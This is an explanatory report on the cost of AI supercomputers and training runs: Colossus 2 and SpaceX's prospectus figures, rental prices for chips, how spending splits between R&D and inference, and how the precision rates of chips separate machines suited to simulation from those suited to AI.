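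A less obvious mistake is to apply an older cost factor to the wrong measure of power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gave a factor of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, with $30 billion for hardware and $14 billion for everything else. Dividing it by 1.14 gives $38.6 billion per gigawatt of IT power, with $26.3 billion for hardware and $12.3 billion for the rest, nearly the same as today's figures. Both versions also give $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power. Most of the apparent 14% fall in cost within a year therefore seems to be a change of unit. Applying the old factor to the IT power of Colossus 2 would give $41.6 billion, about $6 billion too much.

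News stories also report announced totals as if companies had already spent the money. OpenAI's Stargate project was announced as a plan to spend up to $500 billion over four years. That total covers many sites, and the estimated cost of the Abilene site is only about 6% of it. A 2025 forecast put the cost of Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin at over $100 billion once complete. With the current cost-per-megawatt factor and a planned 2,263 MW, the forecast would be $86 billion.

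Some announced plans would cost far more than companies currently spend. Fortune reports that Elon Musk told investors in August 2026 that SpaceX had a "tentative target" of 20 GW of power and cooling by the end of 2027. At $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power, filling that capacity with chips would bring the total cost to roughly $600 billion. Spending that much would take about nine years at the third quarter's rate of AI spending.

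SpaceX could spend faster, but reports of its plans conflict. Sriram writes that the company expects capital spending to stay near its third-quarter level of $19.6 billion. Fakti.bg reports expected spending of $35 billion to $40 billion in the fourth quarter alone. The reports would agree if that range covered the whole second half of the year, leaving about $15 billion to $20 billion for the fourth quarter. Even at $40 billion a quarter, SpaceX would take nearly four years to spend $600 billion.

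### The $2.7 million megawatt

The most misleading published figure for Colossus 2 comes from SpaceX. SpaceX's *DRS*, a confidential March 2026 draft of its prospectus, puts "data center construction" at $2.7 million per megawatt for the site's first two clusters, compared with an industry benchmark of $12.3 million. The public version omits both numbers and says only that construction costs were "considerably lower than industry benchmarks".

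The $2.7 million per megawatt almost certainly excludes chips, though this isn't stated in the draft. If it included them, the two clusters, which had 430 MW of computing power, would have cost about $1.2 billion in total, or about $5,300 for each of their 220,000 GPUs. That is roughly a quarter of the chip price implied by the $7 billion estimate for the older Colossus. The benchmark also suggests that chips are excluded, because it is close to Epoch AI's $12 million per megawatt for construction alone and to the $11.7 million that Pilz and colleagues quote from the property firm Cushman & Wakefield for a data centre without its computing hardware.

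Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing* nevertheless treats $2.7 million per megawatt as the cost of the AI infrastructure. It compares this with the $1.25 billion a month that Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX for computing capacity, and concludes that SpaceX could recover its investment in under a month. It also says payback would take 2.2 months if the cost were double. These claims are inconsistent, because doubling a payback period of under a month gives less than two months.

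The larger problem is that the calculation leaves out the chips. Assuming computing equipment costs $26 billion per gigawatt of IT power, and using SpaceX's own figure for construction, the first two clusters cost about $13.9 billion. Anthropic's payments would take about 11 months to cover that, not counting electricity and staff. The true payback period is probably longer, because the payments also cover capacity at Colossus 1, and this estimate leaves out the cost of that site.

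The $2.7 million may still be a fair figure for the building works, because reusing a warehouse saves money and the figure may leave out the power supply. The planned gas turbines alone would cost more than twice as much as building the first two clusters. If SpaceX built all of Colossus 2 this cheaply, the 946 MW in operation in June cost about $27 billion instead of $36 billion. SpaceX's overall spending is about $33 billion per gigawatt. That is between Epoch AI's $38 billion and the roughly $28 billion that such cheap construction would imply, so the company probably builds more cheaply than average.

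### What public machines cost

Public supercomputers are much cheaper than the largest company machines. Pilz and colleagues price Frontier and El Capitan at $600 million each and describe them as the most expensive government projects. The table compares Frontier and its predecessor Summit with two company machines by hardware cost in 2025 dollars. The last two columns divide the cost by the number of AI chips and by peak power, including cooling.

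| Machine | Owner | Hardware cost | Cost per chip | Cost per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit | Public, US | $200 million | $7,200 | $15 million |
| Frontier | Public, US | $600 million | $15,900 | $15 million |
| Meta GenAI 2024a | Meta | $900 million | $36,600 | $23 million |
| Colossus | xAI | $7 billion | $35,000 | $23 million |

Per megawatt, the company machines cost about 1.5 times as much as the public ones. Discounts could explain the whole difference, since companies have reportedly paid 1.5 to 2 times as much for chips as the national laboratories have. A general cost factor therefore tends to overestimate the price of a public machine. For Frontier's 40 MW, Epoch AI's typical figures give a hardware cost of about $820 million, over a third more than the reported price.

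El Capitan looks even cheaper for its performance. It has 22% of Colossus's performance at 16-bit precision for less than 9% of its hardware cost, or about 2.6 times as much computing per dollar. A discount alone probably doesn't explain a difference that large, so the $600 million may not cover everything the laboratory paid for, or the estimate for Colossus may be too high.

Published prices for the same public machine can differ because some are contract values from before construction, and the final bill may be higher or lower. A contract can also include several years of operation along with the hardware. Pilz and colleagues left out prices when they were too unsure what was included, and converted the rest to January 2025 dollars, so their figures may not match the original announcements. Most of the prices they found were for public machines, so the 15% discount in their formula may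 be too large for ordinary companies and too small for national laboratories.

### The cost trend and the $200 billion projection

The hardware cost of leading AI supercomputers rose 1.9-fold a year (90% interval 1.8 to 2.1) between 2019 and 2025, after adjusting for inflation. Pilz and colleagues calculated this from machines that were among the ten most powerful in the world when they opened. Between Summit and Colossus, the cost of the leading machine rose 35-fold while its performance rose 57-fold. A dollar therefore bought about 1.6 times as much computing in 2025 as in 2019, and most of the growth in performance came from spending more.

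If the trend continues, the leading machine's hardware will cost about $200 billion in June 2030. The researchers calculated this by multiplying Colossus's $7 billion by 1.9 for each year. They describe the method as simplistic and note that the growth rates of company machines alone would give higher values. The building would add about $90 billion, since they expect the machine to need 9 GW and assume construction costs $10 billion per gigawatt.

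Colossus 2 had $24.6 billion of computing equipment in June 2026, about 1.8 times the projected $14 billion. The December estimate of 1,246 MW corresponds to $32.4 billion of computing equipment, while the projection implies about $19 billion for that month. The hardware cost of the largest machine has therefore grown about 2.4-fold a year since March 2025.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the power method multiplies every site's power by the same amount, so the estimated cost grows only as fast as the power. If SpaceX got a better price for its chips, the estimate would not reflect it. The company's accounts provide some independent support. It spent $36.3 billion on AI between January 2025 and June 2026, and even if only half of that went on hardware for Colossus 2, the machine cost more than the projected $14 billion.

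Current construction plans suggest that the lead over the projection will shrink. Fairwater Wisconsin would have about $59 billion of computing equipment when it reaches its planned full size in 2028. The projection for June of that year is $50 billion. If Fairwater is finished by June 2028, the leading machine's cost would have to grow about 1.8-fold a year, slightly slower than the historical trend, to reach $200 billion by June 2030.

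At today's cost per gigawatt, $200 billion of hardware would need about 7.7 GW of IT power, 3.4 times what is planned for Fairwater. That fits the 9 GW of facility power that Pilz and colleagues project separately, so their cost and power forecasts are at least consistent. They expect power to be a bigger obstacle than money. When they made the projection, Amazon's cloud business was already planning to invest more than $100 billion in 2025, although across many sites. SpaceX's AI business now spends at a rate of about $66 billion a year.

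If no one site has enough power, companies could train models across several campuses. A company might then spend $200 billion on hardware for a single training system by 2030 without any one machine costing that much.

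## What a training run costs and what else company machines do

A training run costs far less than the machine it runs on. The hardware for Colossus cost about $35,000 per chip. At that price, a machine with 100,000 H100s costs $3.5 billion, but a run that occupies it for 90 days uses only a small part of its working life. Most estimates of a model's training cost therefore multiply the chip-hours used by the hourly price of renting a chip.

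### From chip-hours to dollars

The basic formula is:

Cost of a run = number of chips × hours × price per chip-hour

For 100,000 H100s and 90 days, this gives 216 million chip-hours. At an assumed $2 an hour, the run costs $432 million. A similar formula gives the amount of computing:

FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of peak performance that the run achieves. At 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision, the example run performs about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Training at 8 bits could nearly double that for the same money, since the bill depends only on how long the run takes.

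A rate of $2 an hour was about right for 2024 and 2025, but rents have since risen. According to World Journal's *算力仍缺、Nvidia舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升*, the research firm Silicon Data put the H100's rental price at just under $2 an hour in early 2026 and nearly $3 by August. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* reports that Nebius, which rents out AI chips, raised its on-demand list price from $3.85 to $4.50 an hour in October. Long contracts are cheaper. SMM's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates* describes a Chinese provider's offer of a five-year lease at 14.58 yuan, or about $2, an hour.

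| Basis for the price | Price per H100-hour | Cost of the 90-day run |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed rate for 2024 and 2025 | $2.00 | $432 million |
| Five-year lease in China, October 2026 | about $2.03 | $437 million |
| Silicon Data index, August 2026 | about $3.00 | $648 million |
| Nebius list price, October 2026 | $4.50 | $972 million |

$3 is a reasonable middle value for a run on newly rented H100s in late 2026. The rate depends more on when the contract was signed than on when the run takes place, because a company that signed a fixed-price contract two years ago still pays the old rate.

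The size of this year's increase is uncertain. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* and *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), from the Russian site iXBT, both cite figures that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz took from Ornn Data. One reports that H100 rents have risen 35% since January, and the other reports 54%. The higher figure may compare current rents with those expected under steady depreciation. Asianet Newsable describes increases of 9% to 143% that way, and iXBT's list has the same lowest and highest figures. The rise wasn't steady either, as H100 rents fell to about 23% below their January level in the first quarter.

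### When only the FLOP are known

Outsiders often have an estimate of a model's training compute but don't know how many chips the developer used or for how long. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use this formula:

Cost of a run = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which made it the largest known training run in a mid-2026 summary by Epoch AI. At 40% utilisation, that equals about 351 million H100-hours, or $700 million at $2 an hour and $1.05 billion at $3.

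Utilisation is the weak point of this method, because halving the assumed figure doubles the estimated cost. Denain and Wu assume only 15 to 35% for Chinese companies' runs on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower memory and slower links between chips. They expect lower utilisation for reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from their scores. Their article gives 5 to 20%, but its appendix gives 1 to 10%.

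If there is decent evidence of how many chips were used and for how many days, the first formula is safer because it doesn't require a guess about utilisation. Epoch AI used it to estimate the cost of training OpenAI's GPT-4.5, assuming 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, 90 to 165 days and $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. The geometric midpoints of these ranges give about $390 million. Using all the low values gives $130 million and using all the high values gives $1.2 billion, but the three assumptions are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction.

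### Writing off owned hardware

A company that owns its chips doesn't pay rent for them. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, developed an alternative for this case. They charge a run for the value its hardware loses while the run lasts, and add the cost of electricity. The simplest version assumes that the hardware loses the same amount of value every year:

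Hardware cost per chip-hour = hardware cost per chip ÷ (years of use × 8,760 × share of hours in use)

A $35,000 chip used constantly for four years costs $1.00 an hour. The building and its equipment cost about $17,500 per chip at Colossus, which adds $0.13 an hour if they last 15 years. Each chip there needs about 1.9 kW including cooling, so electricity at an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour adds $0.16. At the total of $1.29 an hour, the 90-day run costs about $280 million, roughly two-thirds of the estimate for renting chips at $2 an hour. This excludes staff, repairs and interest.

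The cost of the run depends heavily on how long the chips last and how busy they are. If they last six years, it falls to about $205 million. If they last four years but sit idle a fifth of the time, it rises to about $340 million.

The right lifetime is controversial. In late 2025 the investor Michael Burry accused the big cloud companies of overstating how long their chips last to report higher profits. Rental prices in 2026 support the companies' assumption so far. Even the six-year-old A100 costs more to rent than it did in January.

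Writing off the hardware gives a good estimate of what a run costs in a company's accounts. The rental price is a better estimate of what the company gave up by training a model, at least while demand is strong enough that it could have rented the chips to someone else.

### Final runs are a small part of the budget

OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024. Epoch AI attributes about $5 billion of that to research and development and $2 billion to inference. Final training runs cost only about $480 million, or 7% of the total.

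The breakdown draws on reports by *The Information* and *The New York Times*, which had seen investor documents. The documents listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, so it doubled the research figure. If it had assumed three, research and development would come to $6 billion, and the share of final runs would fall from about 10% to 8%.

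The documents date from September 2024, so the last quarter is a projection. They presumably leave out what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products. Epoch AI considers the totals plausible because they fit OpenAI's revenue and reported losses.

One company in one year could be an exception, but figures are also available for two Chinese AI companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which published their research spending when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu compared this spending with the estimated cost of the models each company released. They shifted the release dates by one quarter because companies pay for a model's development some months before it comes out.

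| Company | Spending period | Research and development computing | Share of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The companies spent the rest of the money on running experiments at various scales, generating synthetic training data, and developing models they never released. Developing a model therefore costs about four to ten times as much as its final training run.

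The percentages are much less certain than the general pattern. To see how much the results for the Chinese companies could vary, Denain and Wu recalculated them 50,000 times, drawing utilisation and chip prices at random from plausible ranges. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share would be about 12% (90% interval 6.4 to 23.5%), which is a lower bound because the total still includes the research behind those models. Z.ai's share may be too high, since its published figure covers rented computing but not the hardware it owns.

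These are also shares of spending, not of operations performed. Experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do, because jobs fail and chips sit idle while researchers fix errors, so final runs probably account for a somewhat larger share of operations than of spending.

Companies behind the leaders can copy what has worked elsewhere, so they might spend relatively less on experiments. MiniMax's figure fits this idea, but Z.ai's is close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to test it.

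### Research and inference in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's computing bill grew to $16.3 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that inference used roughly half of the company's computing that year, up from about a quarter, and research used the rest.

For Anthropic's 2025 spending, Epoch AI relied on press reports of $4.1 billion for training and a profit margin that implied $2.7 billion for inference. The total of $6.8 billion is a little below the $7.33 billion in computing and infrastructure costs for that year in Anthropic's prospectus, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*.

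The prospectus also covers the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in those six months. It spent $2.38 billion of that on serving paying customers and at most $640 million on free access.

| Company and period | Research and development | Inference for users | Research share |
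|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $8 billion | about $8 billion | about 50% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| Anthropic, January to June 2026 | at least $5.9 billion | at most $3 billion | at least 66% |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

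Inference grew faster than other uses of computing at OpenAI, but at Anthropic the share of computing that served paying customers fell from 44% in the first half of 2025 to 27% a year later, even though revenue rose 14-fold. Anthropic had too few chips to meet demand, which partly explains the low share. A company in that position can choose how much computing to keep for research, and the split may change again as new chips arrive. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's computing bill for the third quarter of 2026 at nearly $10 billion, more than for the whole first half of the year.

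These categories come from accounting and don't correspond exactly to training and inference. When Anthropic's own staff use Claude, the cost counts as research and development, although it is inference. Anthropic manages its chips as one shared pool and hasn't disclosed how it divides their cost or how much its final training runs cost. If final runs made up between 10 and 23% of its research spending, as at the three companies Denain and Wu examined, they would take roughly 7 to 15% of Anthropic's computing.

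A single large training run no longer takes up much of a leading company's capacity. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, so the example run with 100,000 H100s would have occupied about 6% of its capacity for three months.

### Colossus, a training machine for rent

xAI built Colossus 1 to train its Grok models. Since about June 2026, Anthropic, one of its competitors, has had the use of the entire machine. The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* reports that the chips will mainly run Claude for subscribers, and that SpaceX has moved its own training to Colossus 2. In a passage of the May prospectus that Willison (2026) quotes, SpaceX wrote that it was training Grok 5 there. So within two years a "training supercomputer" had become mostly an inference machine, without any large change to its chips.

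Under the original contract, Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) gives the total for the full term, but either company could leave earlier with 90 days' notice. *SpaceX*, by the newsletter author robonomics, compares these terms with a revised prospectus, which allows notice only after the first three months and puts the number of GPUs at about 325,000.

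Google signed a similar contract on 5 June, agreeing to pay $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029 for about 110,000 GPUs. After 2026, either side can end the contract with 90 days' notice. SpaceX filed its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) two days before signing, so checking Google's terms requires a later version.

Dividing the payments by the number of GPUs and by 730 hours a month gives the hourly price. Google appears to pay more than twice as much as Anthropic:

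| | Anthropic, original contract | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Payment per month | $1.25 billion | $920 million |
| GPUs | about 325,000 | about 110,000 |
| Price per GPU-hour | about $5.30 | about $11.50 |
| H100-equivalents | about 516,000 | about 278,000 |
| Price per H100-equivalent-hour | about $3.30 | about $4.50 |

Most of the difference comes from the chips. Anthropic's share includes about 200,000 older H100s and H200s, while Google presumably gets only the newer GPUs in Colossus 2, each equivalent to about 2.5 H100s in computing capacity. The last two rows of the table adjust for this, using robonomics' estimate that Anthropic rents all of Colossus 1 and about 95,000 of the newer GPUs. On that estimate, Google pays about a third more than Anthropic for the same computing capacity.

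Google's price of $11.50 an hour is still high. Silicon Data's index for the B200, the main GPU in these servers, was $5.50 to $5.80 an hour in August, and Nebius charges $9.50 on demand for the newer B300. Google's contract also covers processors, memory and other components, and it is unusually easy to cancel. Using $11.50 as a general price for chip time would be a mistake. Applying it to H100s would be a worse one, and would put the cost of the 90-day run at about $2.5 billion.

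Anthropic has since rented much more. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* reports that amendments up to October raised the payments to about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. The contracts could be worth up to $120.5 billion in total, but either company can give notice once the fixed periods end in January and March 2027.

SpaceX's accounts show that the larger payments had already begun. One customer provided 34.5% of its third-quarter revenue, according to Business Today's *SpaceX’s AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic*, and Bloomberg identified the customer as Anthropic. Total revenue was $14.58 billion, so Anthropic accounted for about $1.7 billion a month. Sriram notes that SpaceX now earns most of its AI revenue by renting out computing capacity.

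The share of the Memphis machines that SpaceX keeps for itself is harder to establish. Anthropic and Google together rent about 435,000 GPUs under their original contracts. SpaceX had about 670,000 at the two sites in June, so the two tenants would have had nearly two-thirds of them. Both the machines and Anthropic's contract have grown since, and the contract's new reported terms don't include a number of GPUs.

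### Networks for training and for inference

Training and inference can run on the same chips, but they need different networks. During training, groups of chips work on different examples at the same time. Each step usually takes seconds, and the next can't start until the groups have combined the corrections they calculated. A building for training therefore needs fast links between all its servers, and placing the servers close together helps.

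Inference consists of many separate requests, so most of the chips never need to exchange data with each other. A model with a trillion internal numbers, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model needs at least 13 H100s, or in practice two servers with eight chips each. These 16 chips need very fast links between them, but only an ordinary connection to the outside world. A site with 100,000 H100s could hold 6,250 independent copies of the model, and the owner could just as well spread the copies over several cities to be nearer to users.

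A machine built for training can serve users without a new network, although its expensive links between servers are then partly wasted. Converting an inference site to training is harder because it may lack those links. This is one reason an owner unsure about future demand might build for training.

Reinforcement learning has blurred the distinction, because generating the model's attempts is itself inference. A company can do that part on chips with slower connections and send the results to the machine that updates the model. The network cables are also inside the buildings, so satellite images show a site's cooling and power but not which kind of network it has.

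### Other uses, and the missing figures on simulation

Most of the world's AI chips probably don't work for the leading AI developers at all. Epoch AI's estimates for the five largest at the end of 2025 are:

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
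| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The OpenAI figure is fairly reliable. It is based on the electrical capacity the company disclosed, and a separate calculation from its cloud spending gives almost the same result, 1.64 million. The Anthropic figure is less reliable because it is based mainly on a memo in which OpenAI estimated Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 GW. That is about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on computing in 2025. Possible reasons are that Anthropic's capacity grew mostly late in the year and that its chips are cheaper.

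Together the five developers had about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million were in operation worldwide, assuming that chips start running three months after they are sold. The five developers would have used 38% of that total. If the delay is six months, 12 million were running, and the five developers' share rises to about half.

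Much of the remainder is used to select advertisements and posts. Outside analysts estimated that in mid-2025 Meta used about half its AI chips for such recommendation systems. Google has said about half of its machine-learning capacity goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers as well as companies that use Google's Gemini models. Smaller AI developers and models for images, sound, biology and robotics account for some of the rest, but Epoch AI hasn't attempted a full breakdown.

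None of these figures has a separate category for scientific simulation. The biology and robotics entries on Epoch AI's list are AI models trained on data, not simulations. A climate simulation run on rented GPUs would count as cloud use. The amount of simulation on company machines is therefore unknown and can't be assumed to be zero.

AI developers probably use only a small share of their computing capacity for scientific work, since they are short of chips for their own models and customers. But even a small share of the company total could be large compared with public science. One percent of the 16 million H100-equivalents would be 160,000, about 22 times the capacity of Frontier. That comparison uses 8-bit operations, but much simulation needs 64-bit arithmetic, at which many AI chips are far slower.

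## Telling from the chips whether a machine suits simulation or AI

Most simulations run at 64-bit precision, while AI training mostly uses 16 or 8 bits. Data sheets list a chip's speed at each precision, so anyone who knows which chips a machine contains can tell whether it would be fast at simulation, AI training or both. Many machines are fast at both, and for those the data sheets can't show how the owner uses the machine.

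### Why simulation needs more bits than training

A 64-bit number holds about 16 significant decimal digits, a 16-bit number about three, and an 8-bit number about one. The chip rounds the result of every operation to fit. A program that counts up by one in the standard 16-bit format gets stuck at 2,048, because the next number the format can hold is 2,050 and the chip rounds 2,049 back down to 2,048. At 64 bits, the count doesn't get stuck until about 9 × 10¹⁵.

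A simulation advances a physical system in many small time steps. Each step starts from the rounded result of the previous one, so errors build up. For a sum of n positive numbers, the relative error is at most about n × u, where u is the largest relative error of a single rounding. If the chip rounds up about as often as down, most errors cancel and the relative error of the sum is closer to √n × u. After a million additions at 32 bits, the error is about 6% in the worst case and 0.006% if most errors cancel. At 64 bits, the worst case is about one part in ten billion.

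Rounding errors on AI chips can reach the worst case. Mary (2025), a numerical analyst, warns that the matrix units in Nvidia's GPUs always round towards zero, so most of the errors go in the same direction if the average of the data isn't zero.

Some equations also magnify errors. Their condition number is the factor by which a small relative error in the input can grow in the answer. With a condition number of 10⁸, a 64-bit calculation has about eight correct digits, but a 32-bit one may have none.

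Training a neural network tolerates rounding errors better because it doesn't have to follow an exact path. Each step uses a small random sample of examples to estimate how to adjust the model's internal numbers. That estimate is already noisy, and rounding adds a little more noise. If one step overshoots, later steps can correct it. Developers still usually keep a master copy of the model's numbers at higher precision, because very small adjustments would otherwise be rounded away, as in the 16-bit count.

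Programs in real use mostly follow this pattern. In *AI and HPC Applications on Leadership Computing Platforms*, Kwack, Bertoni and colleagues (2025) tested twelve scientific programs on three public machines. All eight simulations used mainly 64 bits. Of the four AI programs, one used 16 bits, two used 32-bit formats, and one, a chemistry model, used 64 bits.

### Chip rates by precision

The table gives peak rates in trillions of operations per second. The V100 figures come from Nvidia (2019) and the H100 figures from Nvidia's product page. The figures for the two Blackwell chips, the B200 and B300, are Nvidia's specifications for eight-GPU servers divided by eight. The MI250X figures come from AMD (2024) and the MI300A figures from AMD's data sheet. The 8-bit rates exclude sparsity.

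| Chip | 64-bit rate | 8-bit rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia V100 | 7.8 | 125 (at 16 bits) | 16 |
| Nvidia H100 | 67 | 1,979 | 30 |
| Nvidia B200 | 37 | 4,500 | 122 |
| Nvidia B300 | 1.25 | 4,500 | 3,600 |
| AMD MI250X | 95.7 | 383 | 4 |
| AMD MI300A | 122.6 | 1,961 | 16 |

The V100's data sheet lists no 8-bit rate, so its ratio uses the 16-bit rate. The MI250X handles 8-bit integers but has no 8-bit floating-point format, so its 8-bit rate overstates how useful it is for modern training.

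Data sheets often list two 64-bit rates, and the table uses the higher one, which applies only to matrix multiplication. For other 64-bit arithmetic, the H100 and both AMD chips are about half as fast, so their ratios double. A comparison that mixes the two rates can be off by a factor of two.

The 64-bit rate of Nvidia's chips rose almost ninefold from the V100 to the H100 and then fell. The B300, a Blackwell chip, has less than a sixth of the V100's rate. The Next Platform's *Sizing Up Compute Engines For HPC Work At 64-Bit Precision* observes that many customers moving to Blackwell would pay more for less 64-bit performance, and suggests buying used H100s instead. Nvidia's next chip, Rubin, partly reverses the cut. Its preliminary specifications give 33 trillion operations per second at 64 bits and 17,500 trillion at 8 bits, about 530 times as many.

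### How the order of two machines changes

TOP500's *June 2026* (2026) lists Frontier at 1.353 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s on Linpack and Microsoft's Eagle at 0.561 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, so Frontier is 2.4 times as fast at 64 bits.

Comparing 8-bit performance requires the number of chips. The US Department of Energy's Leadership Computing site lists 9,856 servers for Frontier, more than the 9,408 used in Epoch AI's figures. Each server has four MI250X chips, and each chip has a peak of 383 × 10¹² operations per second, so the 39,424 chips together have a peak of about 15.1 × 10¹⁸ operations per second.

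TOP500 doesn't list how many GPUs Eagle has, but we can work it out from the core count, because the ranking counts the processing units inside a GPU as cores. An H100 has 132 of these units. If each server has eight H100s and two 48-core CPUs, it has 1,152 cores. Dividing Eagle's 2,073,600 cores by 1,152 gives exactly 1,800 servers, or 14,400 H100s. Since the division leaves no remainder, the assumed server design is probably right. Eagle's 8-bit peak is then 14,400 × 1,979 × 10¹², or about 28.5 × 10¹⁸, operations per second.

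| Machine | Owner | 64-bit Linpack score | 8-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | Public, US | 1.81 × 10¹⁸ | 88 × 10¹⁸ |
| Frontier | Public, US | 1.35 × 10¹⁸ | 15.1 × 10¹⁸ |
| Eagle | Microsoft | 0.56 × 10¹⁸ | 28.5 × 10¹⁸ |

Eagle overtakes Frontier at 8 bits, where it is 1.9 times as fast. El Capitan leads in both columns. Its core count implies that it has 45,000 MI300A chips. These chips are fast at both precisions, so a high 8-bit peak doesn't by itself show that a machine is an AI system.

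### Mixed-precision Linpack and "AI exaflops"

HPL-MxP, the mixed-precision version of Linpack, requires a similarly accurate answer but allows a shortcut that Linpack forbids. The machine first solves the linear equations roughly at low precision. It then uses 64-bit arithmetic to compute how far the answer is from satisfying the equations, solves for a correction, and repeats until the error is small enough. For n equations, the number of operations is proportional to n³ for the rough solution but only about n² for each correction, so the machine does nearly all the work at low precision.

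How much faster a machine runs HPL-MxP, the mixed-precision version of Linpack, than ordinary Linpack is a rough sign of its design. In June 2026, El Capitan was 9.2 times as fast on HPL-MxP and Frontier 8.4 times, TOP500 reported. LineShine, which has only CPUs, was 3.6 times as fast. SoftBank's CHIE-4 had the largest gain, at 24.4 times, so its HPL-MxP score of 3.3 × 10¹⁸, from TOP500 (2025), corresponds to only about 0.135 × 10¹⁸ on Linpack. But HPL-MxP contains no neural network, and a high score only shows that the low-precision units work well together on a problem that suits them.

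Announcements often give a machine's size in "AI exaflops". An exaflop is 10¹⁸ operations per second, and "AI" usually means that the figure is a theoretical peak at 16 bits or fewer. Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026) lists Lux, a new machine at Oak Ridge, at 0.3 exaflops at 64 bits, 20 at 8 bits and 40 at 4 bits. Lux could be described by any of these figures, the highest of which is 126 times the lowest.

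The gap can be much wider. According to Nvidia, one rack of 72 B300-generation GPUs has 1.44 exaflops at 4 bits with sparsity but only 0.0001 at 64 bits. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) reports that a machine needed 0.0029 exaflops on Linpack to enter the TOP500 list in November. Counting only the GPUs, an owner would need at least 29 of these racks to reach last place, even though they would total about 42 "AI exaflops".

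Converting such figures to 8-bit operations without sparsity makes them comparable, but they still measure only a machine's capacity, not how it is used. Lux's figure would be 40 exaflops even if its users never trained or ran an AI model on it.

### Memory, network and storage

Arithmetic speed matters only if data arrive fast enough. An H100 can read 3.35 trillion bytes per second from its memory, or about 0.42 trillion 64-bit numbers. To reach its 64-bit peak, it has to perform 160 operations on each number it reads. Multiplying large matrices reuses each number many times, but simulations often perform only a few operations on each number.

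A third benchmark, HPCG, imitates such programs. LineShine, El Capitan and Frontier reach about 1% of their Linpack speed on it. Japan's Fugaku reaches 3.6%, so it ranks third on HPCG despite ranking ninth on Linpack.

The 64-bit rate can be misleading for a simulation limited by memory speed. Rubin has about half the H100's 64-bit rate but reads memory 6.6 times as fast, so it may well run such a simulation faster. The 64-bit rate still matters on the B300, which reads about a trillion 64-bit numbers a second but can do little more than one operation on each, so arithmetic would often limit even these simulations.

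Memory speed doesn't cleanly separate simulation from AI, though. Kwack and colleagues list it as a limit for all twelve programs, including the AI ones. They also show that a faster 64-bit rate may help only a little. If a program spends 40% of its time limited by that rate, doubling the rate makes the whole program 1.25 times as fast.

Simulation and AI both need a fast network. In many simulations, each chip handles one region of space and exchanges values with neighbouring regions at every step. These messages can be small, so the delay before each one arrives matters as much as the cable's capacity. Training more often moves large blocks of data, because the chips have to combine corrections for the whole model. Frontier has one 200-gigabit-per-second connection per MI250X, whereas Nvidia's B300 racks have 800 gigabits per second per GPU.

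Storage is a weaker clue, because the same machine's storage can be designed for both uses. Simulations periodically save the state of what they are modeling, while AI training reads the same examples repeatedly. *Frontier* (2023), a paper on the design of the machine of that name, describes drives inside each server that hold simulation data waiting to be written and machine learning data waiting to be read. Aurora, a public machine at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, also has storage intended for both.

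### Emulating 64-bit arithmetic

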